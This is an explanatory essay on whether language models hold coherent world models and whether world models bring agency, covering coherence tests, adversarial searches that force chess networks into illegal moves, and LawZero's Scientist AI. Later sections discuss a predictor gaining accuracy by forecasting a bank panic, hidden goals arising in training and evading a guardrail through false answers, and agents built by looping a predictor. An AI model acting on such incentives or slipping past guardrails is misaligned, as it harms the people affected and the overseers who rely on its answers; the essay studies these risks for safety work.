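A language model can represent where Lyon is, when Dante died and which container holds the key, and still have no consistent picture of a world. Each representation might work only in the kind of text that produced it, or might contradict another. Many researchers doubt that language models have a single coherent picture. They think the models contain a patchwork of partial, local world models, with many shortcut rules filling the gaps.

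### A patchwork of models and shortcuts

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell approaches this view through the failures of older systems. A network that classified photographs of skin lesions was more likely to label a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because rulers appeared more often beside malignant lesions in its training data. Another network played the video game Breakout skilfully until researchers moved the paddle by a few pixels. Both had learned rules that worked on their training data but had little to do with lesions or paddles.

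Mitchell sees three possible explanations for the much better performance of language models. They may be approximately retrieving memorised text, relying on shortcuts that are more numerous and detailed but still brittle, or using something like the models people use to make sense of a situation. This last kind of model captures causes in a compressed form and can be run forward to make predictions. Using Andreas's scale, Mitchell compares the geography found in language models to a map and their tracking of stories to an orrery, but she knows of little evidence for anything like a causal simulator.

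The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defends a stronger version. In a 2025 essay, he argued that language models make many of their errors because they work without explicit world models, meaning records of a situation that a system can consult and update. One of his examples is that a language model can recite the rules of chess and then make an illegal move. The edits to Othello-GPT are evidence against the claim that such networks keep no record at all, although the record Othello-GPT keeps is not explicit in Marcus's sense.

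Beckmann and Queloz take a milder position. They credit language models with some general principles as well as isolated facts, but stress that the models often use several mechanisms in parallel for one task. In 2025, for example, researchers at Anthropic found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one group of features estimates the size of the sum, another computes its last digit, 5, and the model combines the two. Finding a shortcut inside a model therefore doesn't show that the model lacks a more exact method.

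If the patchwork view is right, a network should do well on familiar material and fail after small changes that wouldn't trouble anyone with a full model of the domain.

### Same place, same options

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, proposed two tests of coherence. The tests apply to any world with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. A small town with six junctions is enough to show how they work:

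```
A --- B --- C
|           |
D --- E --- F
```

North is up, every street is two-way, and no street joins B and E.

Going east, east, south from A leads to F, and so does going south, east, east. From F, the possible moves are north and west. A network that predicts directions should therefore allow the same continuations after both routes. If it allows "north" after the first route but not after the second, it is treating one place as two. Vafa and colleagues call the check for this error the compression test.

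The distinction test checks whether the network can tell two places apart. From A, going east leads to B, and going south and then east leads to E. The only possible next moves from both B and E are east and west, so the next move can't show whether the network distinguishes them. The difference appears one move later, because "east, south" is possible only from B and "east, north" only from E.

The distinction test has two scores, recall and precision. Two sequences of two moves, "east, south" and "west, south", are possible from B but not from E. Suppose a network allows "east, south" and "west, west" after a route to B, but neither after a route to E. Its recall is ½ because it finds one of the two real differences. Its precision is also ½ because only one of the two differences it makes is real. Nobody can go west twice from B.

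These tests build on the Myhill–Nerode theorem from the 1950s, which implies that for any two distinct states, some continuation is valid from one but not the other, though it may be very long. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that ignored the game so far and picked columns at random would choose a legal move in over 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Nearly perfect prediction of legal moves may therefore be almost no evidence that a network has recovered the rules, although perfect prediction would prove it.

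### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to networks trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each training sequence gave a starting junction, a destination and the compass directions between them. The map had 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets. They trained one network on shortest paths, another on shortest paths after randomly changing the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks.

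| | Shortest paths | Shortest paths with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training sequences | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Most probable next turn is legal | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Linear probe identifies the current junction | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression score | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

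The first network scored badly on both new tests, although it found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of junctions. By the usual standards, that result would mean it had learned the streets.

The researchers then forced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with other legal turns, always leaving a way to reach the destination. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced at random, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. At 10%, it fell to 8%. The training routes averaged roughly 40 turns, so at 1% only about a third of the routes would have included a detour, and nearly all of those must have failed. In contrast, the network trained on random walks still produced valid routes 97% of the time when each turn had a 50% chance of being replaced.

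Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that the networks' routes implied. They kept the junctions in their true positions and used real streets wherever possible, adding a false street only when a route required one. Even for the network trained on random walks, the map included streets that left a junction to the northwest but led east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above others. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

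This map probably makes the network look worse than it is. The researchers drew it from routes between random pairs of junctions, and about a fifth of this network's routes between such pairs were invalid. But the network distinguished junctions almost perfectly and handled most detours.

The compression test is also strict. The researchers sampled 30 continuations after one route and checked each turn in them after the other route. The network failed if it gave any turn a probability below 1%. If continuations average 30 turns, the test involves 900 checks. Assuming that failures are independent, a network that failed one check in 1,300 would fail the whole test about half the time, and one that failed about one in 400 would score 0.10. The collapse after detours is therefore better evidence of incoherence than the low compression scores.

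The training data may explain some of the failures. A driver on a shortest path never turns back, so nothing in the data would train the first network to give such turns any probability, although they are legal on two-way streets. Its compression score was lower at junctions with more two-way streets, which fits this explanation. The network may have represented the junctions correctly but predicted only the turns that drivers usually make.

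### Champions and random players

The same researchers tested the original Othello-GPT, which was trained on 20 million random games, and a version trained on championship games. Both almost always made legal moves in ordinary play.

The network trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression and 1.00 on distinction recall, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00 and 0.27. When each move had a 1% chance of being replaced by a random legal one, the championship network completed 66% of games without an illegal move. This fell to 5% when the chance was 10%. The other network stayed at 96% or above at every rate tested. So even if Othello-GPT fills in its board with a "bag of heuristics", those local rules are coherent as a whole.

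Strong players avoid most legal moves, so their games give a network little evidence about whether a missing move is illegal or just bad. The championship network was also trained on far fewer games, about 140,000, so this comparison can't show which difference mattered more.

Vafa and colleagues also tested general language models with a puzzle about three people in three seats. When the clues fixed everyone's position, GPT-4 always gave the right answer. The researchers then gave it two sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible, and asked whether a further clue was consistent with each. GPT-4 passed this version of the compression test only 21% of the time. The size of the puzzle doesn't explain the failures, because there are only six possible arrangements and GPT-4 could reason step by step before answering.

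### Orbits without gravity

In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses. His description could predict where the planets would be, but it didn't explain why they moved that way. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also applies to much more than planets. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits had also learned something like Newton's law.

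The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences from simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. They reasoned that if the network already represented the relevant masses and distances, it should learn this easily and apply it to new cases.

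It did badly. For the planets of our own solar system, the network received the true force at 1% of the points and predicted poor values for the rest. In a larger experiment, the researchers used software to search for a formula that fitted the network's predictions. The correct formula is

*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies and *r* is the distance between them. The software returned a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). When a simple method received the true masses, positions and velocities and made the predictions instead, the software found Newton's law every time.

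The network does not necessarily use these strange formulas as laws. The software had to return some formula, and a cosine of a cosine mostly shows that no sensible one fitted the predictions. The main simulation also left out the planets' pull on one another, so a planet's mass had almost no effect on its path, and representing it would hardly have improved the network's predictions. The researchers partly allowed for this by revealing two true forces from each test system. A network trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses did no better.

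Vafa and colleagues also studied what networks trained on Othello carry over to new tasks. The networks tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. But learning to predict moves still raised a transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96% when it had to predict which colour had more discs. It must have learned more about the board than which moves it allowed next, even if it didn't apply this knowledge consistently.

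In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure on orbits largely to how the network received its data. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. At the start of training, the network has no information that interval 3,500 is next to interval 3,501. Even after training, points on a circular orbit formed four blurred clouds in the network's representation, which is a poor basis for working out distances.

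Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise to the training data so that small errors wouldn't build up. The network then fitted an ellipse and continued the curve when it received a long history of positions, but represented forces when it received only the most recent ones.

This makes sense because Newton's law needs little history. Over a short time step Δ*t*,

*r*(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2*r*(*t*) − *r*(*t* − Δ*t*) + *a*(*t*)Δ*t*²,

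where *r* is now the planet's position and *a* its acceleration, which gravity determines from the current position when the sun's mass is fixed. The last two positions are therefore enough.

In Andreas's terms, the network built an orrery in one case and something closer to a simulator in the other. An ellipse is a compact and accurate model of an orbit, so a network can fail to find Newton's law without relying on shortcuts. Liu and colleagues chose the restriction knowing which law they wanted the network to find. Developers can't impose the same restriction on a language model, which often needs information from many pages back.

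### Searching for illegal moves

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, criticise the 2024 tests for relying on an arbitrary probability threshold. They instead search for a legal sequence of moves that makes a network break the rules. In their chess experiments, an attacking program plays White against the network and picks the legal move after which the network gives the highest probability to an illegal reply.

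They trained 24 networks with 86 million parameters each, using six collections of games and four training methods. None of the networks always played legally. Those trained on the largest collections made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time on ordinary test games. But the attacking program forced an illegal move in 97% of its games against one of these, which had been trained by next-token prediction on 10 million random games.

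A network trained in the same way on 16 million human games from the website Lichess seemed sounder, making an illegal move in only about 39% of games. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the network was steering games towards familiar positions, so they started new games with 30 random legal moves by each player. The attack then succeeded 86% of the time. Networks trained on more games were more robust, whether the games were random or human, which suggests that the amount of data also contributed to the gap between the two Othello networks.

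Because the attacks search for failures, they don't show how often failures happen otherwise. When White played random legal moves after a familiar opening, the Lichess network made an illegal move in only 11% of games. But the attacks do show that a network can make legal moves at a very high rate and still have large gaps in what it has learned about the rules.

Another attack chose moves that made a probe's reading of the board as inaccurate as possible. When the Lichess network made an illegal move under this attack, the move was also illegal on the board that the probe read 81% of the time. The activations often contained the information needed to avoid the mistake, but the network didn't use it. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the boards found by their probes have little causal effect on the choice of move.

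This seems to conflict with Karvonen's experiment, in which deleting a piece from a chess network's activations changed its moves as expected. The results may differ because Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer. By that point the network has mostly chosen its move, so any board information there may be left over from earlier layers.

### Language models as simulators

Researchers can also test coherence by giving a language model a situation and an action and having it predict what happens next. In agentic applications, these predictions let a program try out an action before taking it. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such predictions in five text environments and found that models with enough training captured coherent dynamics. The benefits depended on how complex the environment was and how much of the possible behaviour the training data covered.

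*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey with the same lead author, reports that such models predicted single steps with about 99% accuracy in structured environments such as ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks. This is impressive, but errors add up over a long simulation. If they were independent, only about 61% of 50-step runs would contain none. The models had also learned from tens of thousands of recorded runs in each environment, so the result shows that a language model can learn a small world well, but not that it already has a coherent model of the larger world.

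Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *World Agent*, tested eight language models without such special training. In one part of the benchmark, a model receives a story in instalments and uses software tools to update a record of the story's world. For example, a courier carries a card to a gate, and a guard uses it to open the gate. The model has to record that the courier gave the guard the card, even if the story doesn't say so. Otherwise, the record would correctly show that the gate is open but omit a step that led to it.

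On the nine stories that all the models attempted, they completed 69% to 81% of the required items but satisfied only 51% to 74% of the required relations between events, such as cause and order. Scores fell as the researchers supplied less of the world's structure in advance. The average pass rate for causal relations was 68% when the researchers provided the types of object, the objects themselves and what each could do, but fell to 36% when they provided only a map. Some of this drop reflects the extra work of building more of the world. Another language model also made some of the judgements behind the scores.

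In the other part, the models predicted how a simulated world would change. Chen and colleagues scored them from 0 to 1, deducting points for missed changes and for predicted changes that didn't happen. With the rules written out, the models scored between 0.24 and 0.72 without feedback. With only brief descriptions of the processes, they scored between 0.03 and 0.15. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models rely on the written rules and haven't mastered the dynamics. But nobody could predict exact values from descriptions that omit them, and the models were much better at predicting which rules would take effect (0.28 to 0.50). Their poor long-range predictions are harder to excuse. All eight models scored below 0.25 when predicting the world's state 48 time units later.

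### Writing the model down

A language model can also write a formal model for another program to use. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to turn descriptions of games into lists of players, states, possible actions and the probability of each result. Of 135 attempts at nine games, 134 passed a mechanical audit of details such as whether the probabilities added up to one, but only 28 of those exactly matched the researchers' own version.

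The most common problem was extra structure. In one game, Claude Opus 5 added bids that the task had ruled out and produced a model with 101 states, so a planning program using this model would be solving a different game.

However, the matching score is an imperfect measure of understanding. Claude Opus 5 matched the reference in one attempt out of 27, while the much older Llama 3.3 70B matched it in nine. Agreement also varied more between games than between language models, which Djaffal and colleagues take as a sign that some games have several reasonable formal versions. For instance, one person might treat waiting for a reply as a separate state, while another might leave it out. More worryingly, only four of the 45 combinations of language model and game matched the reference in all three attempts, although the prompt was identical each time. The researchers had turned off extended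 reasoning, which might have caught some errors.

### What the failures can tell us about newer models

People's mental maps are also distorted. In 1978, Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe found that people tend to place San Diego west of Reno, because California is west of Nevada. San Diego is east of Reno. In 2017, William Warren and colleagues had people explore a virtual maze with hidden "wormholes" between distant places. They learned to find their way around, although no ordinary flat map could represent the maze. So Manhattan's impossible flyovers don't prove that a network has no useful model of the streets. But people who know a city can usually cope with one closed road, unlike the network trained on shortest paths.

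The results also depend on how researchers train a network. Random walks produced a better model of Manhattan than shortest paths did. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) improved coherence by changing what a network had to predict. Predicting several tokens ahead made its representations of different routes to the same future more similar, but it could also create false shortcuts. In a small example with the routes A→C→E and B→D→E, a network that predicted two steps ahead also strengthened the link from A to D, which was in neither route. Zhong and colleagues reduced this problem by also training the network to match its own later activations. On small street maps, the average similarity between representations of routes with the same next position and goal rose from 0.22 to 0.38, where 1 means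 they point in the same direction.

The taxi, chess and orbit networks were small and each learned a single task, so their failures are weak evidence about frontier language models, which learn from far more varied text. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on orbits, and the models mostly failed to predict the force on a planet from ten examples. But the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, and a physicist might also have struggled without that information. The models also had to write out hundreds of predictions.

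More recent models do better on some tasks that require a consistent world, though not reliably. In open-ended situations such as sharing scarce resources, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol produced formal models that passed the mechanical audit in all 27 attempts, while the other three language models passed in 16 or 17. Qwen-3.8-Max scored best at maintaining a world in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, but still missed about a quarter of the required relations between events. Neither study included the strongest models available at the end of 2026. Unlike Balogh and Jelasity's chess study, they also didn't search for sequences that would make the models fail, so they may have missed weaknesses that ordinary tests don't reveal.

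## Whether a model of the world brings agency with it

An orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, can show where Mars will be next spring, but it doesn't prefer one orbit to another and can't move a planet. In people, knowing how the world works, wanting it to be a certain way and being able to change it normally come together, so it is natural to suspect that a language model with a good enough model of the world would also start to pursue goals.

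*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) treats intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness as separate "pillars" of agency, each a matter of degree. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness means favouring some outcomes over others when all else is equal. A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities isn't, but it would have a preference if its developers gave one class double weight.

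A world model is part of intelligence in this scheme. Having one pillar without the others might still be impossible. The best mathematical result on this question concerns what an agent must know.

### What agents have to know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They assume an environment with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other through some sequence of actions. The agent always sees the current state and chooses among at least two actions. The probability of each possible next state depends on the current state and the chosen action, and never changes over time. A world model here means an estimate of all these probabilities, so it covers the dynamics that Li and colleagues left out of their definition.

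A goal is a series of subgoals to reach in order, or a choice between several such series. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be to either carry out every step of a repair or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, *n*, is the number of subgoals in its longest series. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent must succeed at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent. If the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this robot must succeed at least 72% of the time.

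The proof uses only the agent's choices, so we don't have to look inside it. Suppose a push opens a sticky door with some unknown probability. We tell a robot that it will succeed if it turns left and the door then opens at most three times in ten pushes, or if it turns right and the door then opens more than three times. A competent robot chooses the direction more likely to succeed. If we raise the threshold to four, then five, and so on, the number at which the robot switches from right to left shows roughly how often the door opens. For a perfect robot, ten pushes give the probability to within about 0.1, and a thousand to within about 0.001.

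An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late. Richens and colleagues proved that the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an event with a probability of 0.5, this gives the following limits:

| Depth of goals | Largest error if δ = 0.1 | Largest error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

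Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one must have an accurate model if its goals are long enough. However, the model's error can be much larger relative to the true probability when an event is rare. An agent that succeeds at least 90% as often as the best one (δ = 0.1) on goals of depth 101 could treat an event with a probability of 0.001 as nearly six times as likely as it is. Richens and colleagues also proved that no method can recover anything useful about the probabilities from the behavior of agents that care only about the very next step, even if they are perfect at that task, so agents need a world model only when they plan ahead.

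In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's conditions. A simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to less general agents and to agents that see only part of their environment.

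The theorem concerns information in the agent's behaviour. It doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan, or that a probe would find one in its activations. A gigantic table listing a good action for every goal and history would meet the theorem's conditions, much as Block's machine can hold a conversation.

The theorem also runs in only one direction, from agency to a world model. Richens and colleagues explain that planning combines a world model with a goal to produce a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, while their method combines a policy with its goals to recover a model. A model alone doesn't determine a policy, because the same street map can guide one driver to the airport and another away from it. But very little needs to be added, since a planning program with an accurate model and any well-defined goal can work out what to do without further experience of the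 environment.

### Predicting people who want things

Language may be a special case, because people with goals wrote the text that models learn from. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that a network can predict a text better if it estimates what the writer believes, wants and intends. Suppose a writer begins by promising the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue the text plausibly, the network has to estimate what else such a writer would believe, even though few people think rutabagas are sentient and they presumably aren't.

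Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia with three kinds of author. The first kind believed one set of statements, the second believed another, and the third believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Each article was a list of ten statements by one unnamed author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles and had it write new ones. About a third of the new articles fitted the first kind of author, a third fitted the second kind, and the rest fitted only the third kind. By the fifth statement of an article, a linear probe could identify the kind of author from the network's activations with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from its average activations for the first kind of author, it wrote that kind's statements 89% of the time.

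The network as a whole had no consistent model of the world the encyclopedia described, because the encyclopedia's articles contradicted one another. It did have a representation of whoever was writing, and changing that representation changed the text it produced.

For evidence about desires, Andreas relies on TruthfulQA, a test whose questions have common but wrong answers on the internet. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of a language model's answers were truthful. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when it contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts gave away the answers, so the model could evidently answer more questions correctly than it normally did. It is less clear that the model represented the professor's desire to tell the truth, because the prompt might have made it continue in the style of careful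 writing, which contains fewer myths. Andreas says that the existing experiments cover only narrow slices of belief and desire.

The pseudonymous writer Janus calls a network of this kind a simulator. Astral Codex Ten retells Janus's story of a user who got a stupid answer from GPT, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer and got a clever one. On Janus's view, the model was continuing a text both times, not trying to answer the question, and only the second text had a clever character in it. Janus compares the network to the laws of physics, which govern a thief and a detective alike. The network can write both characters, and it will write the thief's escape or arrest depending on where the story leads. The goals belong to the characters and disappear with them when the scene changes.

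The comparison is between how physics turns one state of the world into the next and how the network turns one stretch of text into a slightly longer one. It doesn't imply that the network contains a working copy of the thief's mind or the city. The comparison fits best when a network has learned only to predict. Reinforcement learning from human ratings rewards outputs for their effect on the people who rate them, which may give the system lasting tendencies that nobody requested in a prompt.

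The simulator view explains how a system without goals of its own can still behave like an agent. Unlike a model of planets, a good model of human writing has to cover many people's goals, and a prompt is enough to make one of those goals shape the output. The output can also affect people directly. A language model that predicts what a swindler would write next produces a swindler's letter, which someone may receive, whereas a weather model that predicts a storm doesn't produce a storm.

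### Explaining what people write

Scientist AI is the main attempt to build a system that understands the world without having agency. The design comes from LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) likened the system to a theoretical scientist who explains data without planning any experiments.

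Scientist AI estimates the probability that a statement is true, rather than continuing a text. Before training, another program rewrites the data to separate facts from claims, which LawZero calls contextualization. For instance, "Newton has an apple" might become "Newton said 'I have an apple' in 1666", which is true even if Newton was lying. Only measurements, proofs and the results of computations remain as plain facts. If the internet filled up with pages saying that the Earth is flat, Scientist AI should learn more about the people who say it, whereas an ordinary language model would learn to say it too.

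During training, the system has to explain why someone made a claim. The possible explanations must include that the claim is true, and might also include that the author was mistaken or wanted to sell something. The system therefore still models people's beliefs and desires, but as causes of what they wrote. Users would ask it whether something is true, not what a person would say next.

Bengio's original 2025 proposal divided the system into a world model, which produces theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses them to answer questions. Fornasiere and colleagues describe a similar division between a generator, which proposes hypotheses and causal explanations, and an estimator, which estimates how probable they are. For a mathematical conjecture, the generator might sketch a proof and the estimator might assess each step. They accept that the generator may sometimes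 produce misleading or self-serving arguments. Only the estimator has to be neutral, because nothing the generator proposes takes effect without the estimator's approval.

The estimator stays neutral only if its training never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone uses that prediction. This rule, which LawZero calls consequence invariance, excludes reinforcement learning based on outcomes in the world. It also stops developers from choosing between versions of the network by their accuracy in use, because a network can become more accurate by making the world more predictable.

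### The safety case

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical argument that this training is unlikely to produce a dangerous system. The network's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a fixed set of data and some initial assumptions. These probabilities may be wrong, but nobody has adjusted them to bring about any outcome. But a real network only approximates them, and its errors might happen to steer events.

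Developers first choose a harmful event, such as people losing the ability to shut the system down. A guardrail then withholds any answer that, by the network's own estimate, would make this event too much more likely. The network counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail still raises the risk above a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. The central result is

probability that training produces a dangerous network ≤ *C* × *R*.

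Bengio and colleagues group randomly initialised networks by loss and define *R* as the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the probability of a dangerous network is at most one in a million.

The proof is short because it assumes a suitable *C* exists. The important question is whether *C* and *R* are small. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Suppose that, for serious harm to occur, a mental-health chatbot's guardrail has to misjudge 100 risky messages to each of 100 users, and 1% of networks make any given error. If the errors were independent, the share of networks that made all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

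Bengio and colleagues offer this number only as an illustration, and assuming that the errors are independent is very generous. A network that underestimates the harm done by flattery will probably do so with every user, so a single flaw could produce all 10,000 errors. They acknowledge that their estimate of rarity can fail if many equally accurate networks share the same kind of harmful error.

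The rarity of dangerous networks among random ones is also weak evidence that training won't produce them. In his talk, Bengio calculated that random play would have about a 10⁻²⁰⁰ chance of finding a winning series of moves in Go, yet trained programs beat champions. He answers that training rewards Go programs for winning, whereas nothing in Scientist AI's training would reward harm. The argument therefore depends heavily on *C*, which measures whether training for accuracy could favour dangerous networks by accident. Nobody can calculate *C* or *R* directly. Researchers could search for dangerous networks among those with similar losses, but this could only refute the claim that they are rare.

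The safety case also requires that nobody chose the data to steer events, and that even a perfect predictor behind the guardrail would stay within the risk limit. The theorem measures harm by the Bayesian posterior, not by what actually happens, so it gives no protection against a hazard that the data don't reveal. It doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse either.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This goes further than the proofs, because the arguments for accuracy apply only as data and computing power grow without limit. Bengio and colleagues also specify what contextualization must achieve without giving a finished method for it. They require the network to start from random parameters instead of an existing language model, so a full-scale version would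 be expensive.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A forecast can affect what it describes. Suppose a bank has a 30% chance of failing this week if depositors stay calm and a 99% chance if they panic, and that they will panic if a trusted system puts the risk at 50% or more. Forecasts of 30% and 99% would then both be correct, but the 99% forecast would have a lower average loss, about 0.08 bits compared with 0.88, because the outcome is easier to predict if depositors panic. A system rewarded for its accuracy after the event would therefore do better by forecasting 99% and causing the panic.

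Bengio and colleagues reply that training should ask only hypothetical questions, such as how likely the bank is to fail if the system publishes a forecast of 99%. The network gains nothing from the panic, because what happens to the bank never affects its current training. Separate code then looks for a forecast *q* that remains correct once published:

*q* = probability of the event if the system publishes *q*.

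If several forecasts meet this condition, the code selects one using written rules that people can inspect, such as taking the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm. Sometimes no forecast meets the condition, for example when any warning that a bridge will collapse leads engineers to repair it. The code can then select the forecast that comes closest to meeting the condition.

This removes the network's incentive to cause a panic, but someone still has to decide what should happen to the depositors. The design puts that decision in code that people can read. It also depends on good answers to the hypothetical questions, and Fornasiere and colleagues say that how to ensure them is still an open problem.

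### Goals that arise in training

A network might also develop a goal that nobody rewarded. To predict people who make plans, it probably has to represent something about how planning works, and part of the network might start to use that representation to pursue a goal of its own.

Bengio and colleagues give several reasons to think this unlikely. No part of the training signal would favour such a goal. The network keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long plan harder to carry out. To get past the guardrail, it would have to give false answers to many related questions, which would increase its loss. When it reasons in steps, it must state them in ordinary language, so people could notice signs of a plan.

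They concede that the network might have beliefs it can't put into words, so it could have a hidden goal even if its explanations are sensible. In that case they rely on the theorem, and therefore on *C*. Selection by consequences could also return between training runs. Each run uses fixed data, but a company might keep the designs whose predictions please its customers and abandon the rest.

### Putting the predictor in a loop

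The easiest way to make an agent from a predictor is to add a program that uses its predictions to choose actions. Suppose a company wants a customer to pay a bill by Friday. A short program queries the predictor for the probability of payment by then if the company waits, sends a reminder or sends a threat. The predictor returns 20%, 40% and 70%, so the program sends the threat, records the customer's reply and queries the predictor again. The predictor still has no preference about the bill. The program supplies the goal and the ability to act, and together the program and predictor form an agent.

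Bengio now presents this as part of the plan. In April 2026 he told Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, that his way of communicating the idea "could have been better". He had focused on predictors without goals, which left the impression that Scientist AI was incompatible with agency. LawZero first wants to use the predictor as a guardrail for other companies' agents, and then to build an agent by using the predictor to estimate which actions are likely to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal.

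In the example, the program would also check for harm. Suppose the threat would raise the probability of serious harm from 1% to 5%. The guardrail compares log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which would rise by about 1.65. If the limit on that rise were 0.5, the program would have to reject the threat and might send the reminder instead. But many actions that each stay below the limit can add up to a large risk, so Bengio and colleagues say developers must check the whole series as well as each action.

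Their theorem covers only the predictor, not agents built on it. Bengio told Wiblin that the same kind of mathematics could provide guarantees for an agent, but the July paper leaves this for future work. Someone could also run the loop without the guardrail. Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict access to the system for this reason, and Bengio accepts that a person who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the safeguards and tell the system, "fend for yourself".

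## What this means for narrow language tools

Many jobs for a language model don't require an agent. A hospital that wants its leaflets in Polish needs a system that can translate them, and would prefer one that can't do much else. Some researchers would make such a tool safe by withholding the knowledge it would need to cause harm. Others would allow it broad knowledge but strictly limit its task. The first approach can work only if a system can write well without representing much of the world.

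### Keeping the tool ignorant

The most detailed plan for an ignorant AI comes from Eric Drexler, an engineer who wrote it for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, assumes that researchers already have an AI that can build better AIs, but can't tell what it knows. They use it to produce the most compact system that can still learn a wide range of subjects:

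Improve(initial-AI, initial-AI, metric(tasks, min-MDL)) → MDL-distilled-AI

The first term in the brackets is the AI that does the work, the second is the AI it rewrites, and the third is the measure of success. MDL stands for minimum description length, so the smallest system that still passes the learning tests scores best.

Drexler expects this to remove facts, because they take up space and a learner can acquire them later. Vocabulary would go early. Nobody can guess a dictionary without specific knowledge, and he asks whether guesses would produce one for "Chinese, English, Klingon, or Chicomuceltec". Infants show that a general learner can start without knowing any particular language. Most of biology and all of history would go too. Detailed plans for acting in the world would also go, since they consist largely of such facts.

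Teachers would then give copies of the empty learner a controlled course in one subject, which Drexler calls knowledge metering. They could shrink each specialist again to remove its ability to learn, and restart it from the same saved state for every task so that it never accumulates information. His examples include a theorem prover and a designer of hypersonic aircraft, which need little knowledge of politics.

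The plan is weakest where it involves language. People have to tell the specialists what they want, so Drexler adds an interface that discusses designs in "a domain-specific subset of a natural language" and translates them into physical specifications. The system that designs the aircraft can know nothing about people, but the interface has to work out what an engineer means. Drexler also concedes that with informal knowledge of the world, "the extent of inferential knowledge may be extraordinarily hard to judge". For example, a capable learner could pick up something about money, marriage and sleep from a few pages about a family dinner, even if nobody meant to teach it those subjects.

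Shrinking a narrow language tool doesn't necessarily remove its world model, because a model can take less space than the facts it replaces. The octopus's map of the island, for example, took less space than a list of walking times. If engineers shrank a language tool, they might remove many isolated facts and keep the world model that made the rest easy to store.

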